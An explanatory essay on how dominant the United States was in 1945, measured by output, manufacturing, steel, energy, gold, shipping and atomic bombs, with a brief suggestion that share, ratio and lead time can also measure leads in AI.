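# How predominant was the United States in 1945? Output, gold, credit and the atomic bomb, and how they compare with leads in AI

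## What was being measured in 1945, and what is leverage?

The Second World War ended in Europe in May 1945 and in Asia that August. The United States came out of it with the world's largest economy, its largest gold reserve, its strongest navy and air force, and the only atomic bombs. Many other governments owed it money or hoped to borrow from it. Over the next few years it asked a lot of them and sometimes got what it wanted. How far ahead it was is a separate question from how much that lead helped in those dealings. The same distinction applies when comparing its lead with a later one, including one in artificial intelligence (AI).

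### The powers in the second half of 1945

Germany had surrendered, and the Allies had divided it into occupation zones. President Harry Truman returned in August from the Allied conference at Potsdam and told American radio listeners that Berlin was "a ghost city". He thanked God that "this land of ours has been spared". Burton includes the recording in a National WWII Museum podcast and also describes the American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which destroyed 16 square miles of the city in one night and killed an estimated 100,000 people.

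In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) compared the great powers' output in "international dollars", using purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same price in every country. He also collected estimates of what each country lost in the war.

| | Output 1938 | Output 1944 | Output 1945 | People lost | Property destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
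| United States | 800 | 1,499 | 1,474 | 1% | 0% of national wealth |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 362 | 343 | 18–19% | 25% of national wealth |
| Britain | 284 | 346 | 331 | 1% | 5% of national wealth |
| Germany | 351 | 437 | 310 | 9% | 17% of industrial plant |
| Japan | 169 | 189 | 144 | 6% | 25% of national wealth |

*Output in billions of 1990 international dollars. Source: Harrison.*

The loss figures do not all cover the same things. The German figure, for instance, covers only plant in the British and American occupation zones.

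Britain's output in the table was about 17 per cent higher in 1945 than in 1938, but the country had trouble paying for imports. During the war the United States had supplied it through Lend-Lease, which gave allies American goods without immediate payment, but Washington ended this abruptly after Japan's surrender. *Towards Peace*, a chapter of the official history, describes a stream of papers that had already warned the War Cabinet, from the Normandy landings onwards, that external finance would be by far the gravest economic problem of the peace. On 13 August 1945 the economist John Maynard Keynes (1945) wrote in *Our Overseas Financial Prospects* that Britain needed about $5 billion from the United States and was "virtually bankrupt" until it had terms it could accept. In a telegram of 18 August in the files of the State Department (1945), an American official also judged the British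 position "undoubtedly very serious".

The Soviet Union had won the war but was devastated by it. *Counting the Soviet Union's War Dead* (Harrison 2017) defends an estimate of 26 to 27 million dead. A Soviet state commission counted more than 1,700 towns and 70,000 villages destroyed and 25 million people homeless, according to a September 1945 newspaper report (*German Destruction Figures*, Papers Past). Output was about 18 per cent below its 1940 level. *The Soviet Union* (Harrison 1998) puts the real wage of public employees at roughly half its pre-war value. Yet the Soviet Union had 12.1 million people under arms in 1945, somewhat more than the 11.4 million in the American forces, and a large part of that army was in central Europe.

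American advantages could matter in four sets of negotiations. At Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, the Allied governments agreed on rules for a new monetary system and on the founding of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Keynes went to Washington in September 1945 to ask for a grant or an interest-free loan, but in December he came away with a $3.75 billion loan that carried interest and conditions, as British government historians relate in *What's the Context?* (2020). From 1947 the United States bargained over aid with Western European governments that could not earn enough dollars to pay for the American goods they needed. It also negotiated with the Soviet Union over the control of atomic energy and the political settlement of Europe. Truman opened the atomic negotiations on 15 November 1945 with a joint declaration with the British and Canadian prime ministers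 (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders proposed a United Nations commission and acknowledged that in the use of such weapons "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly".

### Share, ratio and lead time

There are three common ways to state a lead. A *share* is one country's part of the world total, in per cent. The *ratio to the nearest rival* is the leader's quantity divided by that of the next country. *Lead time* is how long the nearest rival needs to reach what the leader has now. They can disagree. Suppose that one country leads in both merchant ships and lorries, and that the world has a hundred of each:

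| | Leader has | Nearest rival has | Rival adds each year | Share | Ratio | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 60 | 30 | 3 | 60% | 2 | 10 years |
| Lorries | 40 | 8 | 16 | 40% | 5 | 2 years |

The country is further ahead in ships by share and lead time, but further ahead in lorries by ratio, because the remaining lorries are scattered among many small owners. Which number to use depends on what the leader wants to do. Share matters most if the leader wants to withhold something, because it shows how much the others could still get elsewhere. The ratio matters more against a single opponent. Lead time matters to anyone deciding whether to give in or wait.

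A share also depends on which countries are in the total. On Harrison's figures, the United States produced about 52 per cent of the combined output of eight major countries in 1945. That total leaves out China, India, Canada and Latin America, among others, so it does not establish the familiar claim that America had half the world's output. A ratio cannot be calculated when the rival has nothing, as with atomic bombs in 1945, when the Soviet Union had none. The American share was 100 per cent, as it is in any monopoly, so lead time is the informative measure.

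But lead time is a forecast, and the forecasts of 1945 covered a wide range. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported that the scientists, industrialists and officers who had produced the bomb had no doubt that the Soviet Union could build one within four to twenty years, without any help from the United States. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, at the bottom of that range. The forecast assumed no American help, but Soviet spies had already been sending information out of the project, as the historian Ed Lengel explains to Burton.

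Henry Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, gave the same range but thought the length of the lead depended partly on how the United States behaved while it had it. If Americans went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he thought, the Soviets would trust them less and work harder to catch up.

The same measures apply to a lead in AI. We can measure a company's or country's share of the world's computing capacity, the ratio of its capacity to the next largest owner's, or the number of months its nearest rival will need to match its model.

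### Stocks, flows and the choice of year

Gold is a stock, counted at a given moment, while output is a flow, measured per year. Bombs can be counted either way. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 13 American bombs in 1947. In 1948 the United States built 43 and retired 6, which left 50.

A stock is available immediately but can be spent only once, whereas a flow renews itself. Keynes's remedies for Britain involved both. Exporting more and spending less abroad would change what the country earned and paid out each year. American money would add to what it had in hand and give it time to make that change.

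The choice of year also matters, because 1945 was unusual. American output peaked in 1944 and fell by a little under 2 per cent the next year, but German output fell by 29 per cent and Japanese output by 24 per cent. The American share of the eight countries' output therefore rose from about 49 to about 52 per cent. The ratio of American output to the nearest rival's rose from 3.4 in 1944, when that rival was Germany, to 4.3 in 1945, when it was the Soviet Union.

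Some of the American lead was bound to fade. Harrison finds that Germany, Italy and Japan each ended the war with at least as much industrial plant as they had before it, so their output had fallen much further than their capacity. German output per head rose from 45 per cent of the American level in 1950 to 79 per cent in 1973. American growth from 1938 to 1945 also looks more remarkable than it would from a year of full employment, because much American capacity lay idle in 1938.

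American holdings of gold and atomic bombs kept growing after 1945. The gold reserve grew until 1949. The atomic stockpile grew from 2 bombs in 1945 to 170 in 1949, and peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the NNSA, the federal agency responsible for the weapons. By then the Soviet Union had thousands of its own. The American share of the world's atomic weapons was largest when the arsenal was smallest, so either measure alone gives a misleading history of the bomb.

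### From resources to leverage

Gold, factories and bombs are resources, while leverage is the ability to obtain a concession that the other side would not otherwise have made. Political scientists have long drawn this distinction. David Baldwin, in his 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics*, treats power as A getting B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". He insists that such a statement is incomplete unless it specifies who is influencing whom, and about what.

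Baldwin asks why apparently strong states so often fail to get their way with weak ones. He thinks it more useful to ask whether a state's means suited the task than to conclude that it lacked the skill or the will to use them. A state may have "a great bridge hand" when the game is poker. He grants that money, time and information help in many political situations, but no political resource converts into others as easily as money buys goods. Some even do harm in the wrong setting. Nuclear weapons, he points out, hinder a country that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

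Both kinds of explanation appear in accounts of the 1940s. Steil, in *Keynes*, blames the negotiator, arguing that Keynes understood Britain's debts very well but did his country great harm through arrogance and ineptitude at Bretton Woods. That may be right, but one can explain any failure afterwards by saying that a resource was used badly. Baldwin's approach is less simple, as he admits, but it requires the analyst to say beforehand what a resource is good for, so the analyst can be shown to be wrong.

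Stimson judged beforehand what the bomb could get the Soviets to do. At Potsdam he had raised with Truman whether it was safe to share the bomb with Russia before its citizens had personal liberty. By September he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb "as a direct lever" to bring about such liberty, because the Soviets would resent the demand and resist it. Yet in the same set of papers he described America's part in creating the weapon as "a most potent lever" for getting them to accept a plan for atomic control. He expected opposite results from the same weapon and the same opponent because the requests differed.

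How hard one government can push another also depends on the other's *outside option*, meaning what it has if the two reach no agreement. Keynes thought that without a loan Britain would have to withdraw suddenly from its overseas commitments, accept the position of "a second-class Power", seek charity from the Dominions, live under greater austerity than at any time in the war, and postpone the new Labour government's hopes indefinitely. He also thought that Britain would probably have overcome most of these difficulties after five years, but he still expected his government to take the best terms it could get. In the atomic talks, the Soviet Union's outside option was to build its own bomb, which the Americans estimated would take four to twenty years.

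Crediting a concession to a particular American advantage therefore takes answers to four questions:

1. What did the United States ask for?
2. What would the other side have done without pressure?
3. What did it concede?
4. Which resource moved it?

At Potsdam, Truman had wanted the Soviet Union to declare war on Japan. It did so on 8 August 1945, two days after an American aircraft dropped the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Truman told his radio audience that the Soviet Union had agreed to enter the Pacific war before it "had been informed of our new weapon". Stalin may have known about the weapon from his spies, but nobody had used it to press him. The claim that the bomb brought about the declaration therefore fails on the second question, though the dates alone might suggest it.

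The British loan is a harder case. Washington wanted Britain to end imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire, and to let holders of pounds exchange them freely for dollars. Britain signed, though some in London favoured refusal, confident that the Americans would improve their offer if Britain held out. The Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, persuaded the Cabinet to accept. *What's the Context?* says his main arguments were as much geopolitical as financial, and that he wanted above all to keep close to the United States. If so, credit was only part of what moved Britain. Some of the trade concession might have come anyway, since Keynes had advised in August that Britain should ask for the means to keep its wartime promises on trade rather than try to escape them. A memorandum from before the negotiation is about the best evidence there is of what a government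 would have done without pressure, but Keynes was urging ministers to act, which gave him a reason to make the alternative sound bad.

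## How much of the world's output did the United States produce?

The United States probably produced about a third of the world's output in 1945, measured at common prices. Many people say it produced half. That may be close to right at the exchange rates of the time, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Where "half" comes from

In February 1948 George Kennan, director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, reviewed American foreign policy in *Report by the Policy Planning Staff* (PPS/23). He wrote that Americans had "about 50% of the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its population". He gave no source, and his figure was for wealth, not output.

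A country's shares of wealth and output can differ, and wartime destruction abroad probably widened the difference. But the difference would have had to be very large for the United States to own half of the world's wealth. In 1950 it produced about 27 per cent of world output at common prices, so it would have needed about 2.7 times as much wealth per dollar of output as the rest of the world.

In a passage on the Far East, Kennan also drew a cautious conclusion from his figure. He thought Washington was "greatly over-extended" in its ideas of what it could accomplish there. He expected the disparity to make Americans "the object of envy and resentment", and he did not suggest that it would make Asian governments do what Americans asked.

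Other writers have used the figure of one half for other quantities. *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), a blog post by a teacher of sociology and statistics, quotes David McNally's book *Global Slump*, which gives half as the American share of world manufacturing at the end of the war. McNally also makes a claim we can check, that the American economy was by then larger than those of Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union combined.

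### Adding the rest of the world

In 1945 the United States produced about 52 per cent of the combined output of Harrison's eight countries, or 1,474 billion of 2,807 billion international dollars. Among figures at common prices, this share comes closest to the familiar claim that the United States produced half the world's output. The eight countries are the five powers whose output was given earlier, plus France (101 billion), Italy (92 billion) and Austria (12 billion).

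Harrison also collected 1938 figures for most of the rest of the world, to compare the resources each wartime alliance controlled. Wartime figures for many of these places are unreliable or do not exist. As a rough test, we can assume that each place produced as much in 1945 as in 1938 and add their output one group at a time.

| Countries added | Their output | Running total | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
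| The eight powers | 2,807 | 2,807 | 52.5% |
| Smaller European countries | 474 | 3,281 | 44.9% |
| China, without Manchuria | 321 | 3,601 | 40.9% |
| British colonies, including India | 285 | 3,886 | 37.9% |
| Independent Latin America | 250 | 4,136 | 35.6% |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa | 115 | 4,251 | 34.7% |
| Other colonies, the Middle East, Turkey, Thailand | 311 | 4,562 | 32.3% |

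*Billions of 1990 international dollars, rounded. The eight powers' output is for 1945 and everyone else's for 1938. Source: calculation from Harrison's tables.*

The American share falls to about 32 per cent. The assumption behind the lower rows is crude, but no plausible correction would raise the share to half. For that, the countries outside the eight would have had to produce only 141 billion between them, 92 per cent less than in 1938. If their output was 20 per cent below its 1938 level, the American share was 35 per cent, and if it was 20 per cent above, the share was 30 per cent.

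The likely errors also work in opposite directions. The table probably overstates the output of China, which was at war from 1937, then had a civil war, and by 1950 produced only about 240 billion even with Manchuria included. It almost certainly understates the output of Latin America, which escaped the fighting and by 1950 produced more than 400 billion, though that figure covers a few more territories.

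McNally's comparison fails the same test. American output in 1945 exceeded the combined output of the other seven powers by the same 141 billion. But Europe also includes Poland, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and a dozen other countries, which together produced 474 billion in 1938. Their output would have had to fall by 70 per cent by 1945 for the claim to hold.

Harrison calls his figures "indicative, but not precise". For some colonies he had to assume that output per head equalled a regional average. He also found that a spreadsheet error in the printed book had overstated Soviet output, and he corrected it in the online version of the chapter. The American share calculated from the book is therefore slightly lower.

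The same addition for 1938 gives the United States about 20 per cent of world output, so its share rose by more than twelve percentage points in seven years. Most of the rise came from American growth rather than from losses elsewhere. American output was 84 per cent higher than before the war, while the combined output of the other seven powers was only 12 per cent lower. If those seven had produced as much in 1945 as in 1938, the American share would still have been 31 per cent. These figures do not show how much the war raised the American share, because the other countries would probably have grown in peacetime and the United States was in a slump in 1938.

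### Maddison's world totals

Harrison's estimates draw on those the economic historian Angus Maddison assembled for the whole world. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison put American output in 1950 at 1,456 billion international dollars and the world's at 5,330 billion. The American share was 27.3 per cent, up from 18.9 per cent in 1913. In 1950 the United States produced slightly more than all of Western Europe and 2.9 times as much as the Soviet Union, the next largest economy.

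These totals have been fairly stable. In 1995 Maddison estimated world output in 1950 at 5,372 billion. He lowered the estimate to 5,336 billion in *The World Economy* (2001), and the 2003 figure is a few billion lower still. Estimates for individual regions changed more, with the 2001 revision lowering Asia's 1950 output by 7 per cent and raising Latin America's by 5 per cent.

Maddison's world tables skip from 1913 to 1950, but he also made yearly estimates for the United States. *1946 & all that* (2010), a blog post on the weaknesses of these data, gives his American figures as 1.64 trillion dollars for 1945 and a little over 1.3 trillion for 1946. According to the post, this drop equalled 7 per cent of world output in 1945. World output would then have been about 4.8 trillion dollars, and the American share about 34 per cent. Because the 7 per cent is rounded, the share could have been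 anywhere from about 31 to 37 per cent. The share for 1946 works out at about 29 per cent.

Harrison's and Maddison's figures both suggest that the United States produced about a third of the world's output in 1945. The two estimates are not independent, because Harrison took most of his output levels from Maddison, but he treats American growth during the war differently.

By 1950 the US share had fallen to 27 per cent. US output that year was within about 1 per cent of Harrison's figure for 1945, while output in the rest of the world had grown by roughly a quarter.

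### Common prices and exchange rates

All of these figures use common prices, or PPP. The main alternative is to convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose that a rich country and a poor one each produce 100 loaves of bread and 100 haircuts a year.

1. In the rich country a loaf costs $1 and a haircut $2, so its output is worth $300.
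2. In the poor country a loaf costs 4 pesos and a haircut 2 pesos, so its output is worth 600 pesos.
3. Merchants can trade bread across the border but not haircuts. The exchange rate therefore settles at 4 pesos to the dollar, where bread costs the same in both countries.
4. At that exchange rate the poor country's output is worth $150, and the rich country has two thirds of the total.
5. At the rich country's prices the poor country's output is worth $300, and each country has half.

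Haircuts are cheap in the poor country because wages there are low. Exchange rates don't reflect this difference in prices, so they make rich countries' economies look larger than PPP does. Real PPP estimates cover hundreds of kinds of goods and services and use an average of many countries' prices, not those of one rich country. The resulting unit is called the international dollar.

Nobody made such a worldwide price survey in 1945. As Jutta Bolt explains, Maddison compared countries' output levels in a single year, 1990, and projected them backwards with each country's own record of growth:

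*output in 1945 = output in 1990 at common prices × (real output in 1945 ÷ real output in 1990)*

The estimates for 1945 therefore depend on the relative prices of 1990 and on 45 years of growth statistics for every country. Maddison acknowledged that spending patterns and relative prices had changed a great deal over the long run, and he looked for ways to check his estimates. The most relevant check for 1945 came from the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, who compared British and American output sector by sector using 1937 values. Maddison reports that Broadberry's results were compatible with his own. This supports the estimates for Britain and the United States, but it does little to support those for China or the colonies, where the records are much poorer.

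*Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), which continues Maddison's work, keeps the 1990 price comparison even though newer price surveys are available. It adds a 2011 price comparison for the years after 1990, and a comparison of Britain and the United States in 1909 for the years before 1940. Estimates for the 1940s still rest mainly on 1990 prices.

The American share was much higher when measured at exchange rates. Christopher Lawrence (2018), in *U.S. versus The World (GDP)*, puts it at 40 per cent in 1960 and 39 per cent in 1970, apparently at exchange rates. At common prices it was about 25 per cent in 1960, assuming a steady decline between Maddison's figures for 1950 and 1973. The share at exchange rates was therefore about 1.6 times the share at common prices in 1960. If that ratio also held in 1945 and 1950, the United States produced about 52 per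 cent of world output at exchange rates in 1945 and about 44 per cent in 1950.

That would support the familiar claim, but it extrapolates across fifteen years in which currencies changed a lot. Maddison rejected a more elaborate attempt of this kind by the economic historian Leandro Prados, who had used the relation between PPPs and exchange rates in 1950–90 to estimate incomes as far back as 1820. Maddison thought the results too unreliable to cast doubt on his own estimates.

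Converting output into dollars at exchange rates is especially unreliable for the 1940s, because governments fixed their exchange rates and restricted who could buy foreign currency. In September 1949 Britain devalued the pound from $4.03 to $2.80. Measured in dollars, British output fell by 30 per cent overnight, though British workers were producing as much as before. An estimate of the American share of world output in 1949 therefore depends on whether it uses exchange rates from before or after the devaluation.

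The same problem affects how people read the later decline. In Lawrence's figures, the American share fell from 39 per cent in 1970 to 26 per cent in 1980, and he attributes this to growth in the rest of the world. But at common prices the share was 22.1 per cent in 1973 and 21.4 per cent in 2001. The dollar lost much of its value against other major currencies in the 1970s, which probably explains more of the drop than growth elsewhere does.

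Exchange rates are still better for some questions. A government that wanted American wheat or machinery in 1946 had to pay in dollars, so low prices for haircuts and other services at home did not help it. Exchange rates also make Kennan's figure easier to believe. A country with 40 per cent of the world's output would own half of the world's wealth if it had only 1.5 times as much wealth per dollar of output as everyone else.

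PPP better measures what a country could produce and use at home, including for war, but total output can still mislead. Harrison points out that China's output in 1938 was nearly twice Japan's, yet the Chinese economy collapsed under Japanese attack. Most Chinese output came from poor farmers who had little to spare for an army. It belongs in the world total, but no one could readily have used it against the United States.

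### Pricing wartime output

Output in 1945 is also hard to compare with output in any other year, because American factories were making huge numbers of weapons and stopped soon afterwards. How far output fell depends on how weapons are valued relative to other goods.

Suppose an economy makes 10 tanks and 100 loaves in a war year, and 1 tank and 120 loaves after the war. If a tank is worth 5 loaves, output falls from 150 to 125, or 17 per cent. If a tank is worth 20 loaves, the same quantities give a fall from 300 to 140, or 53 per cent.

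The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, ran into this when it changed its methods in the 1990s. It had been valuing every year's output at 1987 prices, which showed real GDP falling by 25 per cent from 1944 to 1947. Much of that drop arose because defence equipment had been cheap in the 1940s compared with its 1987 price. The new method showed a fall of 13 per cent (Landefeld and Parker, *Survey of Current Business*, 1997).

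The new method, called chaining, compares only neighbouring years. For each pair, the Bureau calculates growth at the first year's prices (L) and again at the second year's (P), then takes the geometric mean of the two results, √(L × P). It multiplies these yearly figures together to measure growth over a longer period. Growth from 1944 to 1945 therefore depends on prices in those two years, not on prices in 1987.

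This affects the world share because Maddison took American growth from 1950 onwards from the chained accounts but kept the series from his 1995 book for earlier years. According to *1946 & all that*, that older series closely follows the one the Bureau abandoned. The post also says that in the chained accounts American output did not regain its 1945 level until 1950. If so, output in 1945 was no more than the 1.456 trillion of 1950, well below Maddison's 1.64 trillion. Using the lower figure in the addition above gives an American share of at most 32 per cent in 1945, compared with 35 per cent using Maddison's. Harrison's figure of 1.474 trillion is close to the chained result.

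The blog's case against the older series is convincing. At current prices, American GDP hardly changed between 1945 and 1946, falling from $223 billion to $222.1 billion. Maddison's data show real output dropping by more than a fifth, which would require prices to have risen by more than a quarter. Consumer prices rose by a little over 8 per cent, and the Bureau's price index for all of GDP rose by 12 per cent, which implies that real output fell by 11 per cent. Maddison preferred the older series largely because he doubted that American output could have nearly doubled between 1937 and 1950. But output doubles between 1937 and 1944 in both series, so the older one has the same problem.

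Some economists think that better prices do not solve the problem. In *Wartime Prosperity*, Robert Higgs argues that the United States had a command economy during the war, so the usual statistics for 1942 to 1946 are either inaccurate or "conceptually inappropriate". When the government decides what factories make and what they may charge, prices no longer show what the goods are worth to anyone. Higgs describes the wartime economy as a huge arsenal in which consumers became worse off, and he says genuine prosperity returned after the war.

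Higgs applies the same reasoning to the slump that followed. In an article for the Independent Institute, he cites official figures in which real GDP fell by 4 per cent in 1945, 20.6 per cent in 1946 and 1.5 per cent in 1947. The fall in 1946 would be the largest in American history, worse than any year of the Great Depression. He considers this depression as spurious as the boom before it. The three falls compound to 25 per cent, the same as the Bureau's old result, so chaining removes about half of the paradox he points to.

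Simon Kuznets, who created the official American income accounts in 1934, also questioned during the war how arms should be counted in national product. He thought that in peacetime they were a cost of protecting society, not part of the economy's final output. But he accepted that a country fighting for survival wants victory as well as consumer goods. He therefore defined a separate wartime measure of national product that included munitions, and tried valuing them by the resources used to make them instead of by what the government paid.

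Kuznets's concession is also the best reply to Higgs. How much the American economy could produce in 1944 is a separate question from how well Americans lived, and during the war the government wanted weapons from the economy most. Harrison treats output as the upper limit on what a country could put into fighting, so it would make no sense to leave out munitions.

If we removed war goods from every country's total, the United States would probably have an even larger share of what remained. At their wartime peaks, the Soviet Union devoted about three fifths of its national income to the war, and Germany and Japan about three quarters. The United States devoted a smaller part of its income, and its economy was much larger.

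Higgs's objection has more force after August 1945. Britain and France needed food, coal and machinery, and they could not pay for imports with tanks. The speed at which American industry could switch to other products then mattered most. In 1946 the output of ships and vehicles collapsed, but consumer goods production, construction and trade rose. Figures for 1946 to 1950 are therefore a better guide to the loan and aid negotiations than the wartime peak.

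### Which estimate to use

| Year | Countries covered | Prices | American share | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | World | Common | 20% | Measuring the wartime rise |
| 1945 | Eight powers | Common | 52% | Comparing capacity for war |
| 1945 | World | Common | 32–35% | Testing the "half" claim |
| 1946 | World | Common | about 29% | The start of peacetime |
| 1950 | World | Common | 27% | The period of American aid |
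| 1945 | World | Exchange rates | perhaps 50% | Buying power abroad, as a guess |
| 1960 | World | Exchange rates | 40% | Buying power abroad |

*Sources: calculations from Harrison (1938 and 1945) and from* 1946 & all that *(1946); Maddison (1950); Lawrence (1960). The exchange-rate figure for 1945 is the extrapolation described above.*

A third is the best unqualified figure for America's share of world output in 1945. A figure of half needs the qualification that it either covers only the major powers' output or is a guess with output valued at exchange rates.

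For dealings with the Soviet Union, the ratio of American to Soviet output is more useful, and it fell from 4.3 in 1945 to 2.9 in 1950. For Britain and Western Europe, the American share of world output measured at exchange rates is more relevant, because they needed goods that they could buy only with dollars. But even that share includes output that was not traded abroad, such as houses, haircuts and restaurant meals.

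## How large was the American share of manufacturing, energy and exports?

Foreign buyers mainly wanted American goods such as steel, coal, wheat and machines, and the United States had a larger share of these than of total world output. In 1947 it probably made about half of the world's manufactures, and it owned just over half of the world's merchant shipping and supplied a third of all exports.

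Most of the evidence comes from the United Nations' *Economic Report* (1948), which covers 1945 to 1947. Its world production figures for industry and energy leave out the Soviet Union for lack of data, so they somewhat overstate the American shares.

### Steel, coal and electricity

The United Nations compared output in 1947 with output in 1937, which it set at 100. American steel production stood at 147, production in the rest of the world at 65, and the world total at 101. These three numbers are enough to work out the American share. The world figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the American share in 1937 (*s*):

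*101 = 147s + 65(1 − s)*

This gives *s* = 36 ÷ 82, or 44 per cent. American output then grew by 47 per cent and world output by 1 per cent, so the share in 1947 was 44 × 147 ÷ 101, or 64 per cent. The same calculation works for other goods.

| | American output, 1947 | Output elsewhere, 1947 | American share, 1937 | American share, 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 147 | 65 | 44% | 64% |
| Pig iron | 142 | 61 | 42% | 63% |
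| Coal | 133 | 81 | 40% | 53% |
| Zinc | 144 | 72 | 33% | 50% |
| Electricity | 211 | 138 | 37% | 47% |
| Cement | 153 | 80 | 27% | 42% |
| Lead | 108 | 72 | 28% | 37% |

*Output in 1937 = 100. Excludes the Soviet Union; coal and electricity also exclude China. Source: calculation from the United Nations.*

Because the published numbers are rounded, the shares could be off by about one percentage point for steel and three for lead. The United States produced none of some materials, including tin and natural rubber.

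Including Soviet output would lower these shares, but the American share of steel would still be more than half. The Soviet Union made 17.7 million tons of steel in 1937 and planned to make 25.4 million in 1951. The American share in 1947 would have been about 56 per cent if Soviet output had only matched its 1937 level, and about 53 per cent if it had already reached the 1951 target. Soviet coal production was reportedly well above its pre-war level, which would put the American share of coal a little under half.

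The ratio of American steel output to the nearest rival's grew even more than the American share of world output. In 1937 the United States made about 2.8 times as much steel as Germany. In 1947 it made nearly 80 million tons. That was about six times as much as Britain made, and a little over four times as much as the Soviet Union made if Soviet output had recovered to its 1937 level.

The United Nations measured total energy production by converting coal, lignite, crude oil and hydroelectricity into a common unit. The United States and Canada together produced 45.6 per cent of the total in 1937 and 54.5 per cent in 1947, while Europe's share fell from 40.4 to 29.2 per cent. The North American rise is larger if measured from 1938, when an American recession had pulled the share down to 41.8 per cent.

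The energy total does not show oil separately. American output of all four kinds of energy combined rose by 38 per cent and output of coal by 33 per cent, so the other three, including oil, together grew faster than coal. Oil output also grew abroad. Latin American energy output rose by 82 per cent, much of it presumably oil, and new production in the Middle East kept Asia's share of world energy almost level. Countries therefore had more places to get oil than steel.

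Some of this dominance predated the war. *Industrialization as a Historical Phenomenon* (Grübler, 1995) reports that by the 1920s the United States made 60 per cent of the world's steel and had 80 per cent of its registered cars. The American share of steel in 1947, with Soviet output included in the world total, was probably no higher than 60 per cent.

### Did America make half of the world's manufactures?

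A share of all manufacturing is harder to calculate because it has to combine steel with cloth, cars and radios. The economic historian Paul Bairoch published the best-known estimates in 1982. Grübler cites them for an American share of 40 per cent by the 1920s. A table in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts the share at 23.6 per cent in 1900. Later writers usually quote Bairoch's figure for 1953 as about 45 per cent. He made no estimate for 1945, so the frequent claim that America then had half of world manufacturing must rest on something else.

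One can reconstruct a figure for 1947 from a pre-war share and two growth rates. If *s* is the American share in 1937, *U* is American output in 1947 as a multiple of 1937, and *R* is the same multiple for the rest of the world, then:

*share in 1947 = sU ÷ (sU + (1 − s)R)*

*U* is fairly well known. The United Nations put American industrial production in the third quarter of 1947 at 63 per cent above its level a decade earlier, and elsewhere put manufacturing activity at about 70 per cent above 1937. The table below uses 1.65 for *U* and several values for each of the other two numbers, which are less certain.

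| American share in 1937 | Rest of world at 70% of 1937 | At 85% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 45% | 41% |
| 33% | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| 40% | 61% | 56% | 52% |

*American share of world manufacturing in 1947, calculated from the formula above.*

A third is a reasonable guess for the American share of manufacturing in 1937. The Depression had hit American industry hard, so the share was probably below the 40 per cent of the 1920s, and the American shares of the goods listed earlier ranged from 27 to 44 per cent. Outside the United States, steel production in 1947 was 65 per cent of its pre-war level, cement 80 per cent, coal 81 per cent and electricity 138 per cent. If manufacturing as a whole outside the United States was at about 85 per cent of its pre-war level, the American share in 1947 was 49 per cent.

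So the claim that the American share was half is much better supported for manufacturing than for total output, though anything from about 45 to 55 per cent would fit the evidence. The share in 1945 was probably at least as high, because European mines in the second half of that year produced only about 60 per cent as much coal as in 1938, while American factories spent most of the year making weapons at full speed. How much higher it was depends on how one values the weapons.

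### Why the industrial shares were higher

A country's share of world output is the average of its shares of each sector, such as manufacturing, farming and services, weighted by the sector's size. In 1946 the American share of world output was about 29 per cent. If manufacturing made up 30 per cent of world output and the United States produced half of the world's manufactured goods, manufacturing would have contributed 15 percentage points of that share. The other 14 points would have come from the remaining 70 per cent of world output, of which the United States would have produced only a fifth.

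Farming and local services, which PPP counts in full, employed most people in poorer countries. American farm output had also grown less than industrial output, to almost 30 per cent above its pre-war level, compared with more than 60 per cent for industry.

The other reason is that so much foreign industry was producing below its capacity. For steel, we can separate this from American growth:

- If American output had stayed at its 1937 level while output elsewhere fell as it did, the American share would have risen from 44 to 55 per cent.
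- If American output had grown as it did while output elsewhere stayed level, the share would have risen to 53 per cent.

Foreign losses raised the American share of steel output about as much as American growth did, whereas American growth explains most of the rise in the share of total output. Germany produced 19.4 million tons of steel in 1937, but its western zones produced only 3.6 million in 1947. With German output at its 1937 level, the American share of steel would have been about 57 per cent instead of 64.

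The United Nations found that the war had damaged about a fifth of Germany's steel installations but had done little damage to steelworks outside Germany and Poland. Germany had 2.3 million metal-working tools in 1945, up from 1.4 million in 1939. Shortages held European industry back, and they made one another worse. Miners were short of food, farms were short of nitrogen fertiliser, and fertiliser plants were short of coal. Transport was an even bigger problem early on. Poland had lost 42 per cent of its locomotives and Yugoslavia 76 per cent, but by mid-1947 the railways of most European countries carried about as much freight as before the war, or more.

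The American lead in steel already looked temporary. European countries other than Germany planned to raise their output from 32 million tons in 1947 to 46 million in 1951, well above the pre-war level. The head of the UN Economic Commission for Europe thought the increase planned for 1948 was highly improbable, but he expected the plan to be delayed rather than to fail. The United Nations also thought that growth in newer industrial countries might matter more in the long run than American predominance. Steel output in Mexico and South Africa had at least doubled, though from a small base.

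American manufacturing output grew during the war even though productivity fell. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, or by almost a fifth in all. In 1948 it was still about 9 per cent below its 1941 level. Many historians had assumed that productivity rose, because workers learned to build ships and aircraft faster with practice. Field argues that this emphasis on learning hides the cost of sudden, radical wartime changes. If Field is right, output grew because the country put far more labour and equipment to work, much of which had been idle in the 1930s. Rivals could do the same once they had coal and food.

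### Exports and ships

| American share of | Before the war | 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| World exports, by value | 14% (1938) | 33% (first half) |
| Merchant fleet | 17% (1939) | 53% |
| Merchant fleet, without laid-up American ships | no figure | 45% |
| Merchant ships under construction | no figure | under 5% |

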